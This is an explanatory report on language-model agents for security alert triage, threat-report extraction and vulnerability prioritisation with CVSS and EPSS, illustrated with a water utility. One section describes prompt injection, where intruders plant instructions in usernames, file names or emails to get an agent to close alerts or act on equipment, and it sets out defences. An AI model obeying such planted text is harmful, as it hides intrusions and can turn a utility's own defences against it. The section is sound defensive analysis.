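| Enriching | Adds that the station supplies a hospital | The alert gets the wrong priority |
| Recommending | Suggests telephoning the contractor before disconnecting the modem | The analyst may follow bad advice, or may notice the error |
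| Closing | Files the alert as contractor work | Nobody looks again, and the intruder keeps access |

Closing an alert is the riskiest of these because an analyst who might have caught the mistake no longer reviews it. Escalating a harmless alert wastes perhaps 20 minutes of an analyst's time.

### How often agents close real attacks

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested agents on this last job. They replayed four days of recorded activity from an office network through a working SIEM, gave each agent one alert at a time, and let it choose its own searches. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from an attack and 1,022 were harmless, according to labels hidden from the agents.

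Five agent designs used the same underlying model. The simplest made a few searches and decided in one pass. The second used each result to choose the next search, and the third ran several separate investigations and took a majority vote. The fourth reviewed and revised its first answer, and the fifth checked its decision by writing and answering questions about it. The designs wrongly closed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

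The agents' search records help to explain why. When searches returned nothing, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts, even though empty results do not rule out an attack. Closing alerts on this basis could be more dangerous in a plant than in an office, because old controllers may keep no useful logs and a forgotten modem sends none to the SIEM. An agent investigating the 02:10 login might therefore get several empty results in a row. The test contained no control-system data, so it did not measure how large this effect would be in a plant.

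Self-review made the model's decisions less accurate. In one review design, the model corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. In the other, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. The model usually went back over evidence already in its text instead of finding more, so the review was not an independent check.

The agents also ran about as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating it, even though closing ends the investigation.

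Tsegai and colleagues designed another agent, AIDA, around these failures. It divides the work among four roles:

1. A strategist decides what evidence to look for.
2. An executor runs the searches and writes the results to a ledger that nobody can overwrite.
3. Once the strategist has committed to a proposed decision, an adversary with a separate context looks for contradictions and missing evidence.
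4. A judge weighs the two sides, demands stronger evidence for closing than for escalating, and can order another round of searches.

AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs. The judge corrected 31 wrong proposals without reversing a correct one. A small open-weight model, Qwen3.5 9B, reached an F1 score of 0.952 in the same structure, close to the main model's 0.958. The small model may interest a utility that wants to keep its logs on its own hardware.

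These figures are less impressive given that two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. An operator could write that filter only after seeing the labels, but its success shows that the headline score mostly measures how well an agent recognises noisy scanning of a website. Only two alerts came from the more worrying stage, when the intruder gained higher privileges, and missing both would barely change the score.

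The attack alerts also belonged to a single campaign, so an agent that closes 40% of them has not missed 40% of attacks, since one escalated alert may be enough to start an investigation. However, precision would fall if attacks were rarer than in the sample, where they made up 18% of alerts. AIDA's scores imply that it wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. If a SOC received 10,000 alerts of which ten were real, the same error rates would produce about ten true escalations and 117 false ones, for a precision of roughly 8%. Analysts could still manage 127 alerts far more easily than 10,000.

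### Newer models and thinner evidence

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models on triaging 135 alerts and reconstructing 25 incidents, with tasks meant to match the level of a junior analyst. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet clearly beat earlier models, especially on the more complex tasks, but still had a lot of room for improvement. Newer models have since replaced both, so their scores probably understate what current models can do.

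The incidents came from public training sites, and Jajodia and colleagues had to rewrite many of the questions. One original question asked for the address responsible for a port scan, which gave away that a scan had taken place. The new version asks whether there is any evidence of one. An analyst on duty gets no such hint, so keeping the original wording would have inflated the models' scores. The researchers also tested the models on tasks published after the end of their training data, to check that they had not memorised the answers.

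Some published results provide almost no evidence of how well language models sort alerts. In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an agent achieved perfect precision and recall, while a set of fixed rules had a recall of 0.75. The test used six invented alerts, and the difference in recall came from just one of them.

Evidence from live work is scarce. Abuadbba, Hicks and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Promise to Peril* that most evaluations take place in controlled settings that lack the complexity of a real network. One of the few studies of daily use, by Singh and colleagues, covers 3,090 queries that 45 analysts in one SOC sent to language models over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help understanding commands and building context, and seldom asked for high-stakes decisions. The study gives no error rate for the models' answers.

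### Explaining an alarm from the plant

A process detector may report only that a combination of readings is unusual. *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to suggest possible causes of such an alarm and things to check. Its premise is that the same reading can be normal or abnormal depending on the actuators. A falling tank level is normal if the outlet pump is running and the inlet valve is shut, but suspicious if the pump is off and the valve is open.

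The system groups recordings of normal operation by the combination of actuator settings. Within each group, it finds recurring patterns and stores the normal range of 13 features, including the average level, the trend and how sharply the reading changes. A language model writes a one-sentence description of each pattern in advance. During operation, an ordinary calculation compares the latest readings with the stored ranges, and a second language model explains the result.

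This division of labour is sensible. Woo and colleagues think a language model should not be given raw sensor readings, because it may report a pattern that isn't there. Here the model receives the results of a calculation, such as which range the readings fell outside and by how much, and an engineer can check its explanation against those numbers.

The design is less cautious with ambiguous cases. Woo and colleagues say the explanations leave the detector's decisions unchanged, but the second model also settles cases where the readings don't reliably match any stored pattern, so it has the most influence when the evidence is weakest. A utility could keep the explanations and send the ambiguous cases to an engineer. Woo and colleagues report consistent diagnoses on public benchmark recordings, but only a trial with operators could show whether the explanations improve decisions in a control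 room.

### Reading threat reports

SOCs also use language models to read threat intelligence, the reports that security companies and agencies publish about attackers and their methods. A typical task is to extract which group carried out an attack, how it got in, and which software flaws it exploited. Each publicly catalogued flaw has a CVE identifier, which a utility can use to check whether its own equipment is affected.

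Early results looked excellent because the test texts were short. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) found that earlier studies had used single sentences or short paragraphs, all shorter than the paper's own 174-word abstract. The researchers tested three models on 350 full reports averaging 3,009 words. The table gives the range of results across the models when they received instructions but no worked examples.

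| Item extracted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking group | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 |
| Campaign (group and start date) | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 |
| CVE identifiers of exploited flaws | 0.67–0.72 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Method of entry | 0.53–0.68 | 0.74–0.83 |

The models found most of the exploited flaws, but around 30% of the identifiers they returned were wrong. Mezzi and colleagues suggest that irrelevant detail causes such errors. A report on one campaign often mentions other groups and older attacks, and a model can confuse these with the campaign itself. A maintenance team working from the extracted list would spend part of its next outage on flaws that played no role in the attack.

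The models did far worse when they had to rely on their training data instead of a report. Given only a group's name and description, they identified between 6% and 17% of the flaws it had exploited. A SOC should therefore supply the report and have the model extract details from it, rather than ask the model about an attacker without one.

The title's claim of unreliability rests on two other tests, one of which measured consistency. Mezzi and colleagues repeated each task ten times with identical input and settings meant to minimise randomness. The scores varied very little, with intervals at most 0.02 wide for extraction and 0.06 for answers from memory. They treat even this variation as a problem, but it is a small one. An average score is also a poor measure of consistency, because two runs can each get 75 of 100 questions right and still disagree on 50 if they fail on different ones.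 An analyst needs to know how often the answer about a particular flaw changes.

The study's results on confidence are more troubling. For CVE identifiers, GPT-4o had an expected calibration error of 0.28, which is the average gap between the probability it assigned to its answers and how often they were right, after grouping answers of similar confidence. If the model were overconfident by that much at every confidence level, answers given with 90% confidence would be right about 62% of the time. A rule that accepted every answer above 90% confidence would then let through many more errors than its designer intended.

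Worked examples and extra training raised scores on some items and lowered them on others, so Mezzi and colleagues' further conclusion that these methods do little to help is too sweeping. Examples raised the F1 score for CVE identifiers from 0.76–0.80 to 0.81–0.85, and extra training raised Gemini's score for methods of entry from 0.71 to 0.87. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2, all now several generations old, so the scores are out of date. The advice to test on full-length documents still applies.

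### POLAR and its answer key

Tang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *POLAR*, published a more optimistic result seven months later. Their system takes a model through four stages instead of asking for everything at once:

1. Triage separates a report into distinct threats and looks each one up in public databases.
2. Static analysis rates severity using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The model chooses the categories, such as whether an attacker needs a password, and the official formula calculates the score.
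3. Exploitation analysis puts events such as the release of attack code in date order, and estimates the probability of exploitation within 30 days.
4. Mitigation finds patches and workarounds and ranks them.

Tang and colleagues collected 12,800 incidents from vendors' advisories, security blogs and repositories of attack code. They ran six general models and three smaller models specialised for security, each with and without POLAR. POLAR improved every model, and the general models usually gained more. The results for GPT-5 are typical.

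| Task | GPT-5 alone | With POLAR |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting a single threat (F1) | 0.665 | 0.916 |
| Separating threats described together (F1) | 0.553 | 0.894 |
| Identifying the CVE (F1) | 0.653 | 0.826 |
| Finding the right patch (F1) | 0.621 | 0.943 |
| Ranking mitigations (Kendall's correlation) | 0.452 | 0.783 |

The size of these gains is hard to interpret because POLAR consults some of the databases that supplied the correct answers. For example, its first stage can retrieve a flaw's CVSS categories from the US National Vulnerability Database, and the test of the second stage checks whether the model's categories match that database. A SOC should prefer looking things up to relying on a model's memory, but the comparison doesn't show how POLAR would rate a new flaw that the database hasn't scored yet, which is when an operator would most want help.

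The exploitation forecasts have a similar weakness. Tang and colleagues scored them against EPSS, which is itself a prediction, so a good score means that POLAR's forecasts match those of another system. Even by this measure, the best model predicted the direction of change correctly in 90% of cases with a steady rise or fall, 63% of those with an abrupt change, and 49% of those where the estimate was stable. The dataset summary also lists all 12,800 cases as confirmed entries in the KEV catalogue, the US agency CISA's list of flaws known to have been exploited. If that is right, the data contain no unexploited flaws, and the test cannot show whether POLAR can distinguish them from exploited ones. Tang and colleagues also claim an advantage over human analysis, but they compared POLAR only with language models.

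Tang and colleagues report that models sometimes added CVE identifiers that the advisory had never mentioned, and they propose checking each identifier against the official catalogue. This would catch identifiers that do not exist, but not real ones that the model wrongly added. In their own example, models reading a Linux advisory added flaws from earlier campaigns, which the check would miss if those flaws are real. Also checking that each identifier appears in the source document would catch these cases, but it would reject correct identifications when an advisory describes a flaw without giving its identifier.

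POLAR's final ranking depends on facts that no public database holds. Its instructions to the model include this formula:

risk = severity × probability of exploitation × exposure × importance of the asset

Suppose flaw A has a severity of 9.8 and a 2% chance of exploitation, and flaw B has a severity of 6.5 and a 30% chance. With the other factors equal to 1, B scores 1.95 and A scores 0.196. Only the utility could supply the exposure value for B. If B is on a machine with no outside connection and an engineer sets its exposure to 0.05, its score drops to about 0.098 and A comes first.

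### The nightly backups

People who work in SOCs also commonly complained that models lacked local knowledge. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. One SOC manager described a model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft. Large encrypted transfers at night look like theft, and the model had no record of the backup schedule.

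Water utilities also see many harmless events that look suspicious. A contractor may log in at 2 a.m. because demand is low, and a pump may run at odd hours to flush a main. The remedy is to connect the agent to maintenance calendars, asset registers and records of approved changes. Practitioners told Thurner and colleagues that this was one of the hardest parts, because organisations own many security products that work badly together. In OT, the barriers between the plant and the business network make this harder.

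Local records can also cause the opposite error. If the calendar shows contractor work at the pumping station that night, an agent may close an alert about a real intruder. This could happen because the entry is out of date or because the intruder has edited the calendar. Phoning the contractor to confirm the work avoids both problems.

About half the interviewees blamed unreliable output on the data their SOC supplied rather than on the model. Thurner and colleagues warn that the interviewees' expertise is in security, so they may misjudge the cause.

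The interviews produced 15 possible uses. Practitioners were happiest to delegate work with language:

- Summarising threat intelligence, which almost all of them found useful.
- Drafting incident reports. One engineer's SOC was still testing this at the time of the interview and later put it into daily use.
- Explaining unfamiliar logs. One interviewee gave a model the manual for a wireless controller and then its log file.
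- Training new staff and answering their questions from internal documents.

They gave mixed reviews to models that write search queries or detection rules, and a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. One objected that "you cannot roll the dice when generating alarms." For triage, most wanted a model to assist the analyst but let the analyst decide. They worried most that tired or hurried analysts would over-rely on the model and stop checking its output, a form of automation bias.

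Thurner and colleagues recorded people's perceptions of the models but did not test whether the models could do the work. Some of the interviews also predate the models in the newer benchmarks. The participants were volunteers, mostly in Western Europe, who had already used language models. Nearly all of them recommended having the model retrieve trusted documents before it answers, but only one reported using this method.

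### Too many alerts to read

The chief information security officers in the study, by contrast, argued that automation is essential because their organisations generate billions of alerts a day. One of them, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, already used a language model to triage "impossible traveller" alerts, which occur when one account logs in from distant places within an implausibly short time.

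Their argument is strong when the alternative is leaving alerts unread. Tsegai and colleagues say analysts face tens of thousands of alerts a day. At five minutes each, 10,000 alerts would take 833 hours, or more than 100 eight-hour shifts. No SOC staffs for that, so people ignore most alerts or suppress them with crude rules. A fair test would compare the attacks an agent misses with those missed under the current arrangement, but none of these studies made that comparison.

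However, high volume is a reason to automate, not necessarily to use a language model. In the sample that Tsegai and colleagues used, three rules produced 96% of the harmless alerts, and the most frequently triggered one fired on every successful login to the mail server. An engineer could switch that rule off or restrict it in an afternoon. A fixed exception for the backup server, limited to its usual destination and hours, would handle the nightly backups more predictably than a model and at less cost. The case for automation also weakens as the volume falls, since a town utility with ten alarms a week can have a person look at each one.

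Practitioners disagreed about how harmful a mistake would be. One analyst considered a wrongly locked account trivial, because an administrator can unlock it the next day, and thought delay was more dangerous. Another called automated action too risky. Both may be right about different systems, since an office account is easier to restore than a pumping station.

A majority wanted language models to err on the side of false alarms. This protects against missed attacks, but it also gives more work to the analysts whose overload was the reason for automating. A SOC would have to decide how strongly to favour false alarms based on how many it can handle.

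### Instructions hidden in the evidence

Language models have a weakness that ordinary detectors lack. A model receives its instructions and the evidence as one stream of text, so it may mistake a sentence in the evidence for an instruction. Planting such a sentence is called prompt injection. Intruders can do this through the usernames they type, the names of the files they leave and the emails they send. A username could, for instance, contain an instruction to treat the alert as routine. Intruders could also plant instructions in threat reports and web pages, which an agent may read for background.

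The damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If it only writes summaries, a successful injection misleads one reader. If it closes alerts, the intruder can hide. If it can also disconnect equipment, the intruder may be able to cause an outage using the utility's own defences. Thurner and colleagues left such attacks off their list of risks, but many interviewees brought them up. One warned that no reliable defence exists yet. Another pointed out that running the model on the organisation's own servers doesn't remove the threat. Local hosting keeps data inside the organisation, but the model still reads the hostile text in the logs.

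Several precautions can limit the harm without relying on the model to recognise an attack:

- Restrict its permissions. The agent in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* could only read data, and the software around it logged every decision.
- Put fixed rules ahead of the model. If every password change on a controller goes to a person, no text in the log can prevent it.
- Send numbers and fixed categories instead of free text where possible. In the plant system that Woo and colleagues designed, the explaining model mainly receives calculated features, and a tank level has no room for a sentence.

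Using a second model to review the first offers limited protection. AIDA's adversary works in a separate context, but it depends on the same retrieved evidence, so a planted sentence could reach both models.

The risk that remains after these precautions is unknown. Mezzi and colleagues deliberately excluded attacks on the model from their study, and Thurner and colleagues collected opinions rather than testing attacks. Tsegai and colleagues replayed a recorded intrusion against web servers, so they did not test an intruder who writes text to manipulate the agent. A SOC could test this itself by planting hostile text in copies of known attack alerts and counting how many more the agent closes than it does without the text. Even if none of 200 such attempts worked, the true success rate for attempts of that kind could still be about 1.5%, and a determined intruder would try other kinds.

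## Predicting which software flaws will be exploited

Besides sorting alerts, operators have to decide which flaws in their equipment to fix first. Engineers at the fictional town utility may have time to update a dozen machines during the next outage, but its equipment has hundreds of known flaws. They would like to start with the ones attackers will use.

### More flaws than staff can check

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published 39,917 flaws with CVE identifiers between 17 March and 31 December 2025, or about 138 a day, according to *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026). In the first three months of 2026, the NVD published 16,255, or about 181 a day. A team that could examine 5% of new flaws in 2025 could examine only about 4% in early 2026 at the same pace.

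No operator uses all the affected products, but even the flaws in those it does use may be more than its staff can fix. FIRST, the non-profit association that manages CVSS and EPSS, cites research in which most organisations fixed 10% to 15% of their open flaws a month. The figure comes from an older description of EPSS that the news site ThreatCluster reproduces.

AI tools that search software for flaws will probably lengthen the list. In May, Empirical Security (2026), which trains the EPSS model, warned of a coming "onslaught of vulnerabilities" after the AI company Anthropic built its Mythos model. It said that Anthropic's security teams had recommended EPSS in response. Empirical Security sells support for EPSS, so it has an interest in the warning. Cisco Talos, in *less panic patching more precision*, also expects a surge in patching. How much AI has contributed so far is unclear, because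 the NVD counts above stop at the end of March 2026 and do not record how each flaw was found.

The growth has already affected how flaws are scored. Martinuz and Ceravolo report that in April 2026 NIST, which runs the NVD, announced it would no longer routinely add its own severity score to a flaw if the organisation that registered the flaw had supplied one.

### CVSS and the KEV catalogue

To produce a CVSS severity score, an analyst picks a category for each of several properties of the flaw, and each category has a fixed number. For a flaw that affects only the component containing it, version 3 combines the numbers as follows, in the form that Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026) give in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*:

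exploitability = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

score = exploitability + impact, with a maximum of 10 and rounded to one decimal place

*AV* (attack vector) is highest if an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, and *AC* (attack complexity) is highest if the attack is easy. *PR* (privileges required) is highest if the attacker needs no account, and *UI* (user interaction) is highest if the attacker needs no help from a user. *C*, *I* and *A* measure the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

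When every metric has its highest value, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. Each of the three losses has the value 0.56, so impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87. The sum is 9.76, which rounds to 9.8. Thousands of flaws have this combination of values and therefore get the same score.

The formula does not measure whether attackers are interested in the flaw. Analysts also disagree about the categories. Hellsten and colleagues cite a survey of 196 professional CVSS users in which respondents rated the same flaw differently, and some changed their own ratings over time.

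CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, by contrast, lists flaws that attackers have already exploited. It has legal weight for US federal agencies, which have 72 hours to fix the highest-risk exploited flaws on publicly exposed systems, according to CrowdSec's *How to prioritise CVEs by real exploitation, beyond CVSS, EPSS and KEV* (2026). Its dates show when CISA listed a flaw, which may be well after the first attack. Attackers may also be using flaws that aren't listed, and Hellsten and colleagues note that requirements such as an available patch can keep dangerous flaws out of the catalogue.

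### How EPSS produces a score

EPSS makes its 30-day forecasts with a machine-learning model trained on past cases with known outcomes. Its developers get these cases from honeypots (decoy machines that attract attackers), intrusion detection systems and security software on individual computers. A flaw counts as exploited in a 30-day period if one of these sensors records an attempt against it during that period, even if the attempt fails.

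The model uses about 1,400 inputs, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. They include the vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, its CVSS categories, online mentions and published exploit code. The model is a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Its developers train it on about a year of data and test it on later months. The model recalculates its estimates for all published flaws daily. FIRST publishes each probability with a percentile, the share of flaws that score the same or lower.

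The daily EPSS calculation does not directly use data on recent attacks. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, in an edition written for the third version of EPSS, gives two reasons. Including this data would give away what commercial partners sell, and it would teach the model to treat a flaw with no recorded attacks as safe, when the sensors may have missed them. The model does use KEV listings, but as one input among many. FIRST therefore tells users to let evidence of actual exploitation override the score.

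Small probabilities add up across a large set of flaws. If a utility's equipment has 200 flaws, each with an EPSS score of 1%, and attacks on them are independent, the chance that someone attacks at least one of them this month is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. But that attack could happen anywhere in the world, and EPSS doesn't account for whether the utility's firewall would block it or what damage it would do.

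### What version 5 changed

FIRST began publishing scores from the fifth version of EPSS on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* lists changes including better model optimisation, refined calibration, new data feeds and an improved classifier for recognising published exploit code. On data from 4 May 2026, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633, on a scale where a perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.025.

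That would be a substantial gain in ranking, but the evidence is one test on one date by the model's own developer. The developer also claims better calibration but gives no figures for it in the announcement.

The new version also changed individual scores overnight. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213*, a history of one flaw's scores, shows a rise from 0.04% to 0.71% on 15 June, and its *CVE-2026-5913* shows another flaw rising from 0.07% to 0.21% the same day. The histories don't include a cause, but the date suggests that the scores rose because of the new model rather than any new danger. An operator whose rule is "patch everything above 0.5%" would have had to add the first flaw to its list that day. Selecting a fixed number of the highest-scoring flaws avoids a sudden change in workload, though the flaws on the list may still change.

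AI could also make the model less accurate between versions. If exploit code becomes easy to write, attackers may start using kinds of flaw they used to ignore, and a model trained on the previous year's attacks would underrate them.

### A test with a fixed budget

In November 2026, Martinuz and Ceravolo compared CVSS and EPSS by allowing each system to select only 5% of flaws, a limit that suits a busy team. They covered flaws published from 17 March to 31 December 2025, then repeated the comparison for the first quarter of 2026.

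They reconstructed each flaw's scores as of 30 days after its publication. They removed withdrawn entries and flaws that CISA had already listed, ranked the rest by each score, and selected the top 5%. They then counted how many of these entered the KEV catalogue during the next 180 days.

| | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws ranked | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Flaws selected by each system | 1,919 | 758 |
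| Later KEV entries | 40 | 11 |
| Of these, selected by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Of these, selected by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Selected by neither | 21 | 6 |

In 2025, the EPSS list of 1,919 flaws included 16 of the 40 that entered the catalogue, a recall of 40% and a precision of 0.83%. CVSS had a recall of 12.5% and a precision of 0.26%. A random 5% of flaws would have included about two of the 40, so the EPSS list was about eight times better than chance. Even so, about 119 of every 120 flaws on it did not enter the catalogue in that period.

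In early 2026, CVSS performed slightly better, with a recall of 36% against 27% and a precision of 0.53% against 0.40%, but only because it identified one more exploited flaw.

The 2025 result is firmer. Of the flaws later added to KEV, 14 were only on the EPSS list and three were only on the CVSS list. If each of these 17 had been equally likely to appear on either list, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 80 trials. This is a rough guide, because several flaws in the same product may enter the catalogue together. Martinuz and Ceravolo ran no significance tests for a similar reason.

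Working further down the EPSS list brought diminishing returns. In 2025 the top 1% (384 flaws) contained eight of the 40, the top 5% contained 16, and the top 10% contained 20. Combining the two systems' top 5% lists did not help much either. Together they held 3,570 different flaws, including 19 of the 40, so a team could have done about as well by going further down the EPSS list alone.

All these scores came from EPSS version 4, since the study's last decision date was 30 April 2026. It is unknown whether version 5 would have found more of the 21 missed flaws.

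### Why the developer's own figures look so much better

Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reported far higher precision in March 2025. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have included 50.7% of all scored flaws and covered 74.6% of the flaws that attackers tried to exploit in the following 30 days. EPSS covered roughly the same share by selecting only 6% of flaws, with a precision of 47%.

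Most of the gap between 47% and 0.83% is due to the base rate, the share of flaws counted as exploited. The company counted every attempt its sensors recorded, against flaws of any age, and saw attempts on about 12,000 flaws a month. These figures imply a base rate of roughly 4%. Martinuz and Ceravolo looked only at new flaws and counted the 0.1% that CISA later listed. Dividing recall by the share of flaws selected removes much of this difference. By that measure, EPSS was about 12 times better than chance in the developer's test and eight times better in the independent one.

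An operator also ranks a different set of flaws from either study, because it ranks those in the products it owns. Its precision will depend on how often attackers target those products.

### Thousands of flaws at 9.8

Scores alone could not determine the CVSS list for 2025. Only 241 flaws scored above 9.8, which left 1,678 places for the 3,743 flaws that scored exactly 9.8. Martinuz and Ceravolo filled those places with the earliest published flaws, so publication date determined 87% of the list.

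The effect of this choice can be calculated. Three of the later KEV entries were above the tie and six were in it. Depending on which tied flaws a team chose, the CVSS list could have contained anywhere from three to nine of the 40. A random choice would give an average of:

3 + 6 × 1,678 / 3,743 ≈ 5.7

Even nine is well below the 16 on the EPSS list, so the 2025 result does not depend on the tie. The early 2026 result does, because CVSS could have captured anywhere from one to five of the 11, and would have averaged 2.6 if ties were broken at random. It captured four because three of the tied KEV entries were published early in the quarter. A fourth, published on 11 March, fell outside the list. With a different tie-breaking rule, EPSS could easily have captured more than CVSS.

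Selecting every tied flaw would avoid the problem but more than double the work, from 1,919 flaws to 3,984 in 2025. An operator that uses CVSS therefore needs a second criterion to break ties. "Earliest first" is a poor one for a plant, and it would be more informative to consider whether an attacker can reach the machine.

CVSS results also depended on who supplied the score. Thirty days after publication, the scores used for the 2025 flaws came from the NVD's own analysts in only 20% of cases and from other organisations, often the vendor, in 63%. The rest had no usable score. When Martinuz and Ceravolo discarded the scores from other organisations, CVSS captured one later KEV entry in 2025 instead of five.

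### Flaws that attackers use before anyone can rank them

By the thirtieth day after publication, CISA had already listed 92 of the 2025 flaws, which the study excluded. CISA listed 40 more over the next 180 days, so about 70% of the flaws that entered the catalogue in those seven months were there before the ranking took place.

Ranking flaws after a week instead of a month helps somewhat. CISA had listed 70 flaws by then, which left 60 to predict. The EPSS list contained 23 of those 60 and the CVSS list 14, though the CVSS list could have contained 21 with a luckier choice among flaws with tied scores.

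Forecasts therefore matter mostly for a minority of the flaws that end up in the KEV catalogue. For the rest, an operator needs to check new entries against its equipment every day and be able to respond outside the normal maintenance schedule. If a plant can't install a patch until spring, it may respond by blocking access to the affected machine.

### Do low scores show that EPSS fails?

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) is much more critical of EPSS. It compares four ways of rating 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024: CVSS, EPSS, the decision guide SSVC, and the Exploitability Index, which uses a neural network and the product's history. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four.

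Because the systems disagree, an operator's choice among them matters, but the disagreement doesn't mean that any of them is wrong. CVSS measures severity, while EPSS estimates the likelihood of attack, and attackers may have little interest in a severe flaw.

Koscinski and colleagues' other finding seems more damaging to EPSS. For each of the 1,226 flaws then in the KEV catalogue, they checked the EPSS score at the start of every month before its listing. Only 244 (19.9%) had ever reached 50%. They concluded that EPSS "underperforms as a predictive tool".

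The conclusion does not follow from that number. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system gives these forecasts:

| Forecast | Number of flaws | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 8 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 50,000 | 50 |

Each forecast matches what happened, yet only eight of the 108 exploited flaws (7%) scored above 50%. Exploitation is rare, and there is seldom enough evidence in advance to call it more likely than not. A system that gave high scores to most of the flaws later exploited would usually have to give them to many that were not. CVSS, for example, gave 7 or more to 12 of the 13 exploited flaws in the Microsoft sample, but it also put more than half of the whole sample in its top three score bands.

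The 19.9% figure also includes 275 flaws that had no EPSS score before CISA listed them. Excluding them raises the figure to about 26%. These flaws show a gap in coverage, since EPSS gave operators no warning of them before the listing, but they can't be used to judge the accuracy of the scores EPSS did give.

FIRST's own figures for an earlier version of EPSS, which ThreatCluster reproduces, are quite different. Around 45% of the flaws that attackers tried to exploit in a month had a score of at least 50%, and attackers tried to exploit about 85% of the flaws with such a score. Many of those were probably old flaws that attackers try month after month. Koscinski and colleagues looked at the period before CISA had confirmed any exploitation, when less evidence was available.

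Their result rules out waiting for an EPSS score of 50%, because an operator that does so will miss most of the flaws that CISA later lists. For example, CVE-2025-68613, which Martinuz and Ceravolo describe, had an EPSS score of only 3.5% a week after publication, though that was high enough for the top 5%. By day 30 the score was 63.8%, and CISA listed the flaw about two months later. Its CVSS score, however, fell from 9.9, set by another organisation, to 8.8 when the NVD supplied its own, and this took the flaw off the CVSS list.

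Someone could test the forecasts by collecting 1,000 flaws that scored about 2% on the same day and counting how many saw an exploitation attempt in the next 30 days. If the scores are accurate, about 20 should. Fifteen or 25 could easily be chance, but 60 would mean that the scores were far too low. The sample has to include flaws that nobody attacked, so it can't be drawn only from the KEV catalogue, which leaves them out.

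Ranking needs a separate test because a system can be well calibrated on average and still put the wrong flaws first. One such test lets each system select only a fixed number of flaws. In 2025, EPSS did well on this test compared with CVSS, but it missed most of the flaws that were later added to KEV.

EPSS would also be of little use if its scores rose only after the danger was public, as Nucleus Security's *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* argues they do. The company, which sells software for managing flaws, examined 22 of the 122 flaws that CISA added to its KEV list between October 2025 and March 2026. The median change in EPSS score was 121 times larger after listing than before. Some increase after listing is expected because KEV is one of the model's inputs, and a ratio like this becomes very large when the earlier change is close to zero. It would be more useful to know how many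 of the 22 already ranked near the top before CISA listed them.

### Why industrial products may be poorly served

A model can pass all these tests overall and still predict poorly for one kind of product, and there are good reasons to suspect this happens with PLCs and other OT.

EPSS is trained on attacks recorded by sensors that are mostly suited to office software and internet services. A decoy web server attracts constant scanning, but few organisations run security software on a controller, and an intruder inside a plant's network may not pass any sensor that reports to EPSS. Risk Based Prioritization's *Introduction to EPSS*, a guide for practitioners, says EPSS is best suited to flaws that attackers can exploit remotely in enterprise environments. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, similarly advised that the second version of EPSS is useful to organisations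 whose systems resemble the source of its data.

Undetected attacks lower a flaw's score. If attackers try to exploit 2% of a group of controller flaws each month, but sensors detect only one in 20 of these cases, the training data will show exploitation of 0.1% of the group. A model perfectly calibrated to that data will give these flaws a score of 0.1%, which is 20 times too low. Better training methods cannot fix this, because the data look the same whether an attack was missed or never happened.

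Targeted attacks can also leave an exploited flaw with a low EPSS score, whatever the product. The blogger 蔡小靚 (2026), in *Day 9｜EPSS*, gives the example of a flaw in Juniper network equipment that was in the KEV catalogue but had an EPSS score of only 1.7%. Attackers needed local access and had used the flaw in a few selected intrusions, so widespread scanning did not reveal it. Critical infrastructure operators have particular reason to worry about targeted attacks.

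There are few direct measurements for industrial products. None of the evaluations above reports results for them separately, and a sample of 40 KEV entries would probably contain too few industrial products to measure recall anyway.

The closest study is by Hellsten and colleagues at Aalto University and the defence company Lockheed Martin. They reconstructed a network like those of the Ukrainian electricity companies that attackers disrupted in December 2015, and collected scores for 592 flaws in its software. They write that remote devices, such as those in substations, get very low EPSS scores because criminals struggle to make money from attacking them. The median EPSS score among the 113 flaws they analysed in detail was 3%, which is high for EPSS. 蔡小靚 found in September 2026 that a flaw at 3.6% ranked above 89% of all others. But the median in Hellsten's study combines flaws in substation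 devices with flaws in the computers that supervise them, so it doesn't show whether the devices score lower.

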